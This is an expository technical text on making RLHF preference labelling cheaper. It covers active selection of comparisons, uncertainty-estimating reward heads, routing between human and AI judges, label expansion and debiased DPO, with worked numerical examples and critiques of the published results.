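A project can save money by replacing human labels with rules or AI judges, or by buying fewer human labels and choosing comparisons from which the reward model will learn more than it would from an average one. The second approach is a form of *active learning*, in which the next examples to label depend on what the model has learned so far. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method already did this by training several reward predictors and asking people about the cases on which the predictors disagreed most.

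### Why a random pair is often wasted

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a model was sampled 16 times on a prompt asking whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. One pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person can only choose between these at random, yet the label costs as much as any other. Another pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and a label on that pair trains the reward model on which reading people accept.

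A label also provides little information when its result is predictable. If 95% of people would prefer the first answer and the reward model already predicts this, the label provides at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit when people are evenly split.

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of comparisons as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to learn as much as possible from each one. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard measure of what a comparison contributes is

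$$I = p(1-p)\, x x^\top$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins and $x$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time. If the two answers have the same features, $x$ is zero and the label contributes nothing. The most useful pair is therefore a close contest between answers that differ.

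### Fresh answers from the current policy

If people label all the comparisons in a single batch, the policy may stop making the mistakes those labels cover and start making others that nobody has labelled. Asking people to compare a new answer with one from the starting model doesn't help much, because they usually prefer the new answer.

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, continuous collection reached much higher win rates than a single batch with the same number of labels, even when the pairs were chosen at random from the current policy's answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. In one version, both answers in each pair came from the current policy. In the other, one came from the previous round's policy and one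 from the starting model. The first version finished with a win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21, compared with 91.7% and −2.63 for the second. This is only modest support, because a reward model supplied both the labels and the scores, and the win rates are less than a point apart.

### Picking the pair on which predictions differ most

Fresh answers still include many near-duplicates. To avoid them, Asghari and colleagues built a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. A large network, the *backbone*, turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and a small network called a *head* turns that list into a reward. They used one main head to train the policy and 100 others to measure uncertainty. The extra heads added well under 5% more parameters.

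Each of the 100 heads adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network compensates for the random one on answers similar to those already labelled, so the heads' predictions converge there, but the random networks make the heads' predictions differ on unfamiliar answers.

At each step, the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and every head predicted the probability that the first answer in each pair would win. The pair whose predictions had the highest variance went to the labeller.

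Three heads are enough to see how this works. Suppose they make the following predictions for the two pairs in the sentiment example.

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." over "Positive sentiment." | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| "positive" over "Neutral" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.1067 |

The average prediction is 0.50 for both pairs, so a single reward model could not be used to choose which one to label, but the variance across the three heads can. All three heads predict that the first pair is a toss-up, and a label won't change that. Their predictions for the second pair all differ, so at least two must be wrong.

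Suppose a person prefers "positive". If the three heads are equally likely hypotheses, Bayes' rule raises the weight of head 1 from 33% to 60% and lowers that of head 3 to 7%. The combined prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.71, whereas a label on the first pair would leave it at 0.50. On average, a label on the second pair provides 0.35 bits of information about which head is right, while a label on the first provides less than 0.001 bits. The actual method trains all the heads on each new label instead of reweighting them, but it also picks pairs whose labels should be more informative.

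Asghari and colleagues chose their published examples using heads that had not been trained on any labels. Differences between random heads can reflect only how differently the backbone represents two answers, so at first the method mainly filters out pairs of near-duplicate answers. Learned preferences affect the choice only later.

### Keeping the policy from collapsing

After each batch of labels, the main head's predictions train the policy. If an answer $y$ has probability $p$ of beating another answer, the update changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

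$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

and a separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge*, prevents a failure they had seen in earlier continuous methods. Those policies improved for a while and then deteriorated. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of this, but the resulting policies were not as good as those trained with the nudge.

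Every pair enters the update in both orders. With $p = 0.7$ and no nudge, the better answer gets a push of +0.20 and the worse one −0.20. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability does not determine which other answers become more likely. Over thousands of updates, probability could shift away from the sensible answers that the policy samples, and the nudge adds a small net push back towards them. Geng and colleagues saw a related problem with DPO, in which training made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely.

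### What the tenfold saving includes

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the reduction from 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, because the full method and the single-batch baseline differ in several other ways.

The single-batch baseline had no nudge and trained its policy on one random pair of answers per prompt. The continuous method also used the answers its reward model ranked best and worst out of the 16. It then repeated the process on 64 more prompts that had no labels, using the two best and two worst answers, so each set of 64 labels supported training on 128 prompts. These additions require more computation but no more labels, and a team could try them with a single batch too.

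A fairer test of selection compares the full method with continuous training on randomly chosen pairs, which also has the nudge and the extra training. Selection improved the win rate in that comparison too, but Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only for the full method. They also found that updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, was not competitive with their continuous method, so their results give no reason to expect the same saving in labels from DPO, which also updates the policy directly.

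A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labels in these experiments. It is much larger than the Gemma model, so its choices are hard for Gemma to predict, as people's would be. But it draws each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula the smaller reward model assumes. It also applies the same standard to every pair, while human labellers differ from one another and get tired.

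The Gemini model also calculated the win rate, so a policy that learned to exploit the model's mistakes would have had a higher win rate. A method that learns faster from labels may also learn to exploit those mistakes faster. Separate human judgements of the final policies would have tested whether this happened.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels chosen by their method would match one billion in a single batch. They fitted the curve described earlier, $w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b}$, to each method's win rates and extended both. If the single-batch curve has constants $a_1$ and $b_1$ and the efficient one has $a_2$ and $b_2$, then $n$ selected labels match

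$$m = a_1 \left(\frac{n}{a_2}\right)^{b_2/b_1}$$

single-batch labels. The saving $m/n$ therefore grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_2/b_1 - 1}$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the ratio $b_2/b_1$ must be about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230. With 2.5, it would be about 3,500. Small errors in the fitted exponents therefore change the answer enormously.

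The largest single-batch run used 200,000 labels, so the projection to a billion labels extends that curve by a factor of 5,000, using a formula that cannot level off. A billion human labels would cost $670 million at the summarization price of $0.67 each, so nobody is likely to test the projection.

### Rules that pick different pairs

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active methods cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. These methods differ in which pairs they select for labeling.

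Several of the same researchers had tested the highest-variance rule before, with worse results. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing two answers from the 100 that Gemini Nano wrote for each prompt. A reward model based on Gemini Pro simulated the labels. The language model stayed fixed, and only the reward model that picked its best answer was trained. The most efficient rule was *double Thompson sampling*, which draws two versions of the reward model at random, one after the other, and takes the answer each scores highest.

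The highest-variance rule needed more labels to reach the same win rates. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it can waste labels on answers already known to be poor, whose exact rewards don't matter. Double Thompson sampling compares only answers that might be the best. But the later Gemma experiments used the highest-variance rule. It may waste fewer labels there, because a policy that improves during training writes fewer poor answers.

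In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward under a policy trained with DPO. They reasoned that the biggest corrections come from pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly. When the policy is 90% confident in a ranking, the DPO update is nine times as strong if that ranking is wrong than if it is right, so the method depends on finding enough wrongly ranked pairs.

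The experiments used two models of about 800 million parameters, one trained to continue film reviews positively and the other to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, comparing the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with ones written by people.

| Task | Labels | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, largest reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% |
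| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

Choosing the first 128 labels made almost no difference, because the starting model had no information about preferences to guide the choice. With 256 selected labels, the film-review model came close to the result from 512 random ones, a saving of slightly under half. That saves little money at this scale, since 256 human labels cost about $172 at the summarization price. The researchers retrained the model from its starting point after every 128 labels, which makes sense only if labels cost more than computation.

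*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends almost the opposite: labeling pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because they are the most ambiguous. This follows from the $p(1-p)$ factor in the information formula, but it works only if the answers also differ in substance. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) guard against near-duplicates by calculating the entropy of each head's prediction, which is at most 0.69 in their units, and discarding the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. In the three-head example, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." have an average entropy of 0.69 and are discarded, while "positive" and "Neutral" have an average of 0.45 and are kept, even though the average prediction is 0.50 for both pairs.

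In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) chose comparisons by adapting the Swiss tournament system from chess, which pairs players with similar scores. They added a rule that favours informative pairings, and the combination beat all the other methods they tested when labels were scarce.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorists usually model the problem as a *contextual dueling bandit*. For each prompt, a learner picks two answers and finds out only which one the labeler prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) takes this approach. The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total amount by which the learner's choices fall short of the best policy over $T$ comparisons. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per comparison shrinks towards zero.

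Some methods can choose comparisons that reveal little. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines "optimistic" methods, which favour answers with uncertain rewards because those rewards might be high. Suppose there are three possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An optimistic method may be unsure how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so it makes both more likely. It then compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one.

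Li and Yan proved that one such method has at least a 16% chance of remaining well below the best policy for up to $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ comparisons, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward allowed and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is more than 240 million comparisons. Always taking one of the answers from the starting model can also fail if that model writes mostly poor answers that lose every time.

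Their own method compares an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it. Its regret grows in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so halving the average regret takes $2^{\beta+2}$ times as many comparisons, or about 4.3 times when $\beta$ is 0.1. However, the proof covers only a single situation with a fixed list of possible answers and no prompts. The bound also grows at least with the square of the number of answers on the list, and a language model can write too many different answers to list.

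Other proofs avoid this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained regret that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ and with the number of features to the power 1.5. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that also grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and becomes tighter when earlier comparisons cover the features more evenly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* bounds the number of labels in terms of the problem's difficulty.

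These results rule out some bad strategies but don't predict how many labels a real language model will need. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran a version of their method that replaced a quantity from their proof with an estimate. After three rounds, that version's win rate was 74.1% on prompts like those used in training, compared with 72.5% for ordinary DPO on fresh answers. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged these results. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where the labels came from running the code, their version solved 18.8%, compared with 14.5% for ordinary DPO.

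### When random choice does as well

Selecting the comparisons that seem most informative doesn't always work better than choosing at random. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a test on existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on the one that seemed most informative. Three selection rules, including Thompson sampling and highest variance, did no better than random choice. The researchers suspected that the simplest rule favoured comparisons on which people disagree, where labels add little information. They also warned that their set-up might understate the benefit of selection.

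*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports better results on the Reddit comparisons and on a similar set for news articles. Its method needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on the first set and 68% fewer on the second. The method selects comparisons the reward model is uncertain about, but also spreads them across different kinds of prompts. Selecting by uncertainty alone can produce many variations of the same difficult case, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Both studies measured how well a reward model learned, but neither trained a policy.

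Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to selecting comparisons for policy training in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by the method of Muldrew and colleagues, in the version that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, selection did not consistently improve win rate, whether the labels came from reward models or from GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as a cycle with random pairs.

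Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already informative enough for a random pair to work well. If so, much of the saving in continuous training comes from the fresh answers, and selection adds little. But they tested only one selection rule, which did not use disagreement between reward models. The 20-fold delay would also matter less with human labellers, who are much slower and more expensive than a reward model.

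Selection made training more stable in one case. With one reward model as the labeller, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with huge variation between runs. Training on selected pairs left its average accuracy unchanged. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for stronger models.

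Singhal and colleagues tested using disagreement between reward models to choose comparisons for policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with a reward model labeling in place of people. Their method had higher win rates than DPO trained on random fresh pairs with the same number of labels, up to 30,000. An earlier method based on disagreement came second. However, Singhal and colleagues' method also trains on synthetic labels for prompts on which its reward models agree, so the advantage doesn't come from selection alone. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from a single run.

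### Selection with real annotators

Christiano and colleagues had people label comparisons on which reward models disagreed, but for simulated robots and games. In the language-model experiments that collected new labels during training, from Dwaracherla and colleagues' to Singhal and colleagues', a model supplied the labels. Muldrew and colleagues needed to repeat each experiment many times, so they considered human labels impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists delays, the need for a suitable interface and the variability of people's answers as difficulties with human labelling.

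Delays are a particular problem for continuous collection. At 64 labels per step, 20,000 labels take more than 300 steps, and each step has to wait for the slowest person. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose comparisons in batches so that many people can label them in parallel. Larger batches lose some of the benefit of choosing comparisons, because the choices can't depend on labels from the same batch.

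Selected comparisons may also be harder to judge. Suppose people choose the more popular answer 84% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 70% of the time on selected ones. A label on a selected pair then carries at most 0.12 bits of information about which answer is more popular, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary pair. To make up for this, each selected label would have to be about three times as useful in other ways. The simulated labellers also become less consistent on close pairs, but only as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so they don't reflect the added difficulty of long or technical texts. Some of the work Liu and colleagues review therefore chooses the annotator along with the comparison, so that difficult pairs go to people with the relevant expertise.

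Comparisons chosen for training one policy may be less useful for training the next. Many later projects, including several that trained different models, have reused Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes collecting preference data cheaply, without tying it to a particular algorithm, as an open problem. A team that expects to replace its model within a year should weigh the cost of relabelling against any money it saves by selecting comparisons.

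## Combining a few human labels with many synthetic ones

For summarization, a human label costs $0.67 and a synthetic one $0.06, so $10,000 buys about 15,000 human labels, or 7,500 human labels and 83,000 synthetic ones. The simplest way to use such a mixture is to pool the labels and train on them as if they came from one source, as Lee and colleagues did in one run. Pooling works reasonably well if the judge's mistakes are random but fails if they are systematic.

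### Why pooling fails

Suppose that on some kind of question people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but the judge picks the shorter one only 30% of the time. If a dataset contains $n$ human labels and $N$ judge labels on such questions, the shorter answer wins this share of them:

$$\frac{0.6\,n + 0.3\,N}{n + N}$$

With 500 human labels and 500 judge labels, the share is 45%, and the reward model already learns to score the longer answer higher. With 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the share falls to 31%. Adding judge labels therefore moves the reward model further from people's preferences, while also reducing the random error in the share.

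People would have to supply more than two-thirds of the labels on these questions to keep the order right. Repeating the human labels in training gives them more influence, but each of the 500 would have to be repeated more than 40 times to outweigh 10,000 judge labels. A project can do better by choosing which comparisons people label, by training a model on the human labels to label the rest, or by measuring the judge's error and subtracting it.

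### Routing comparisons to people or a judge

*Routing* sends some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, trained a predictor to decide how to divide them. They first collected MultiPref, more than 10,000 comparisons that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled. They then trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and scored each one on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

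The predictor is a quadratic regression fitted to these results. It estimates a mixture's RewardBench score from how many comparisons of each kind, such as those with long prompts or two similar answers, went to people. The researchers could then compare new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest estimated score.

The chosen mixture used human labels for only about 37% of comparisons but scored higher than MultiPref with all human labels. The researchers found similar patterns in three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons may not need a human label, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model.

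Having people label 37% of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $2,500, compared with $6,700 for labelling all of them. But the predictor was trained on a dataset that people had already labelled in full, so a project saves money only if it can reuse a predictor trained on someone else's data. The researchers also used RewardBench both to fit the predictor and to evaluate the mixtures, so the improvement may be partly specific to that benchmark. They measured the improvement in reward models, not policies.

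#### Finding the judge's likely mistakes

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in the judge's labels. GPT-4o labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on those labels. For each comparison, they then subtracted the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it preferred. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, while a small or negative gap means it doesn't.

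They repeated the following steps for several rounds:

1. Sort the comparisons by this gap and keep the labels with the largest gaps.
2. Reverse the labels with the most negative gaps, without consulting anyone.
3. Ask people to label comparisons whose gaps are low but less extreme.
4. Train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times.

The researchers left out many doubtful comparisons in the early rounds and readmitted most of them later, as the labels improved. They ran the procedure on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (about 9,700) and 7% of the Reddit summary comparisons (about 6,500). The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy with DPO on the full datasets and measured its win rate against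 its SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for training | Anthropic conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

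The targeted labels appear to do better than full human labelling, but the experiment gave them an advantage that a real project would not have. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of Reddit's. They then used the corrected labels as the human answers in both training and the accuracy tests. The 9,700 "human" labels therefore contained information from all 161,000 comparisons in the Anthropic set. A project that paid people to label only 6% of its comparisons could not correct them this way.

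The correction also made the labels unusually predictable. A reward model trained on the final Reddit labels was 89.6% accurate. By the earlier formula, if people agree with one another 77% of the time, a model can predict their labels with at most 87% accuracy. This limit does not apply to the corrected labels, because a reward model had decided a fifth of them.

The targeted procedure did perform much better than random selection from the same corrected labels. In a test on the Anthropic data that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised reward model accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without any human labels, accuracy reached only 75.7%. Adding human labels without giving them extra weight or excluding doubtful comparisons raised this only to 75.8%, since people had labelled just 5% or so of the full dataset by then.

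Systematic errors are harder to find this way. If GPT-4o usually prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns the same preference. When GPT-4o wrongly chooses a longer answer, the gap is then large and positive, so the label seems trustworthy. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons from the trusted group. This should reveal a judge that gets the task wrong, but it could easily miss an error confined to one kind of answer.

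### Expanding a small set of labels

A model trained on a few human labels can also label new comparisons itself. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT. They trained it with DPO on 2,000 comparisons, 3.3% of the 60,000 in the public UltraFeedback dataset, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to every prompt, and the answer with the higher implied reward under DPO was labelled as preferred. For example, if training has made one answer three times as likely as it was under the SFT model and the other only twice as likely, the first is preferred. The policy doesn't have to follow instructions for judging, so the method suits models too weak to judge answers when prompted.

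In a test of the second round, comparing the policy's probabilities with the SFT model's produced a win rate of 19.6% against GPT-4. Using the policy's probabilities alone produced 12.4%, since these also favour answers that were common before preference training. PairRM, an outside reward model, produced 13.7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM did worse than the comparison with the SFT model because it stayed fixed as the policy's answers changed.

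To limit the damage from wrong labels, they replaced the hard labels on the least confident 10% of comparisons with soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1. They measured confidence with a version of the policy that exaggerates the changes made since the previous round. Together, these steps raised the final win rate by only about one point, so most of the improvement came from the expansion.

The results below are win rates against GPT-4 on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Zephyr model was trained from the same Mistral base and SFT data, but with preference labels for all of UltraFeedback.

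| Model | Original labels used | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the small set | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Small set plus three rounds of expansion | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr | About 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-4 produced the original labels, which come from UltraFeedback, although Kim and colleagues describe them as human. GPT-4 also judged the responses on the benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn much of a single judge's preferences from 2,000 of its labels. Because people disagree, 2,000 human labels might be a less reliable starting point. The study did not compare the method with full human labelling.

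Longer answers explain part of the improvement. Adjusting for length reduces the lead over Zephyr from 11.1 points to 3.6. The third round raised the unadjusted win rate from 19.9% to 21.1% but lowered the adjusted rate from 16.2% to 15.4%. On MT-Bench, the two models scored almost the same, 6.94 and 6.87 out of 10.

Even with expansion, the policy did better with more original labels. After two rounds, its adjusted win rate was 10.4% with about 500 original labels, 12.4% with 1,000, 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with 6,000. Ordinary DPO on the same 6,000 labels reached 11.4%, nearly as high as Zephyr with ten times as many, so matching Zephyr was a fairly easy test. The expanded policy also trained on fresh answers of its own, which can help regardless of who labels them, while Zephyr learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

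### Subtracting the judge's error

*Debiasing* measures a judge's error on comparisons that people have also labelled, then subtracts it from results on a larger set. Suppose a judge prefers a new policy's answers to an old policy's on 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge prefers the new policy 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The judge overrates the new policy by 12 points, so the corrected win rate is

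$$70\% - (72\% - 60\%) = 58\%$$

Pooling all the labels would give 69.5%. The human labels alone give 60%, two points above the corrected figure. The judge rated the new policy two points higher on the 500 pairs than on the 10,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to favour it.

#### A corrected training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied this subtraction to DPO. Let $\ell_i(z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on comparison $i$ if its label is $z$. Write $\hat z_i$ for the judge's label and $z_i$ for the human one. Their method, Debiased DPO, trains the policy to minimize

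$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

The first sum covers the $N$ comparisons that only the judge has labelled. The second covers the $n$ comparisons that both a human and the judge have labelled, and estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss.

If the judge and the person agree on a comparison, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it simplifies to $m$, the implied reward of the person's preferred answer minus that of the other answer. Each disagreement therefore contributes $-w_j m/n$ to the total, and training lowers the loss by increasing $m$.

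This push stays equally strong as the gap widens, whereas the push from an ordinary DPO label weakens. A policy that memorized the few disputed comparisons could lower the loss without limit while learning nothing useful about other prompts. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes a policy from a class of limited complexity, an assumption that fits large language models poorly.

The weight $w_j$ adjusts for differences in where the answers came from. Suppose the model that wrote the judge-labelled answers is twice as likely to write one answer in a human-labelled pair as the source that wrote it, and three times as likely to write the other. That pair then counts six times. These ratios multiply across tokens, so small differences can produce very large weights for long answers. If every token in two 100-token answers is 5% more likely under that model than under the original source, the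 weight is about 17,000. A few such pairs could dominate the correction, so it is safer to collect human labels on the same kinds of answers that the judge labels.

Xia and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. One part of the limit is proportional to $\sqrt{1/N}$ and another to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $N$ is the number of judge labels, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep the second part the same. Extra judge labels reduce only the first part, so they can't replace human labels.

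#### How well the correction worked

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated a judge by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in datasets whose labels they treated as correct. They supplied the correct labels for a random 20% of the comparisons. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on either the pooled labels or a fully correct dataset.

| Task | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | All labels correct |
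|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, simulated judge | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, simulated judge | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversations, simulated judge | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversations, real judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These results are win rates. A sentiment classifier compared the film reviews with those from the SFT model, and GPT-4o mini compared the summaries and the first set of conversations with reference answers. The policies had only 125 million parameters for the film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. Only the summarization task and the simulated conversation test used human labels.

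Reversing labels at random tests how well the method handles noise, but the method was designed for systematic bias. The last row shows a more realistic test, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standing in for people and evaluating the results. The two models agreed on 62% of comparisons. Debiasing closed about 60% of the gap between pooled and fully correct labels, compared with 90% for the summaries with random errors.

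All the human-labelled comparisons in the simulated tests were random samples from the full dataset, so those tests don't show whether the weights work when answers come from different sources. Xia and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the correct 20% of labels alone. For the Reddit summaries, a fifth of the dataset is between 13,000 and 18,000 comparisons, depending on which count is right. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised reward model accuracy by only about 1%, so a policy trained on that fifth alone might have performed about as well as the debiased one.

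Xia and colleagues also tested a related method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, which estimates preference probabilities without the Bradley–Terry formula. In one summarization test, the judge's labels matched a stronger model's on 78% of comparisons. The win rate was 77.6% with pooled labels and 79.0% after debiasing. It rose to 82.4% when the researchers gave the human-labelled comparisons more weight, which used information in the human labels that subtracting the judge's error alone had left unused. Fully correct labels gave a win rate of 84.3%.

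### What a judge is worth

The win-rate example shows the reason for the extra weight. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge agrees with people on 78% of pairs, the corrected estimate of 58% has a standard error of 2.1 points. The correction removes the judge's systematic error but adds random variation from the disagreements, which almost cancels the benefit of 10,000 extra labels.

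A weighted average of the corrected figure and the human figure works better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for the corrected figure:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, \tilde s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the person prefers the new policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde s$ is the same for the judge. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.56. The estimate becomes 58.9%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

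Without a judge, people would have to label about 690 pairs to reach the same precision. At the summarization prices, the 190 extra human labels would cost about $130, while the judge's 10,500 labels cost $630. Using the judge makes sense here only if its labels have become much cheaper relative to human ones, or if it agrees with people more often.

#### From agreement to value

With unlimited judge labels and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

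$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Human labels alone give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(s)/n$, so the judge multiplies the value of each human label by $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

Suppose the two policies are equally good and the judge errs equally often in each direction. Both $s$ and $\tilde s$ are then 1 half the time, and each has a variance of 1/4. If the agreement rate is $a$, both are 1 on a share $a/2$ of pairs, so the covariance is $a/2 - 1/4$. Dividing by 1/4 gives

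$$\rho = 2a - 1, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{1}{1-(2a-1)^2} = \frac{1}{4a(1-a)}$$

Without the weighting, the variance comes from the disagreements alone and equals $(1-a)/n$. The value is then only $1/(4(1-a))$.

| Agreement rate | Correlation | Value of a human label, best weight | Value of a human label, simple subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
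| 78% | 0.56 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.78 | 2.50 |

Below 75% agreement, simple subtraction is worse than ignoring the judge. The simulated judge of Xia and colleagues agreed with the correct labels 60% of the time. At that rate, using simple subtraction to estimate a win rate would lose as much precision as discarding more than a third of the human labels. The lack of a comparison with human labels alone therefore matters more, although the arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly to training.

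People's disagreements with one another limit the value of even a perfect judge. If two people agree at a rate $A$, putting the highest possible accuracy from the earlier formula into the expression for value gives at most

$$\frac{1}{2(1-A)}$$

When policies are evenly matched, a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 2.2 if people agree with each other 77% of the time, or 1.9 if they agree 73% of the time.

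A high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is useful when one policy usually wins. If a policy wins 78% of the time, a judge that always picks its answer agrees with people on 78% of pairs, but its choices have zero correlation with their labels and don't help estimate the win rate. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge with an agreement rate of $a$ can overestimate or underestimate the win rate by as much as $1-a$. A judge with 78% agreement could therefore give an estimate anywhere from 38% to 82% for a policy whose true win rate is 60%.

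#### The factor-of-two limit

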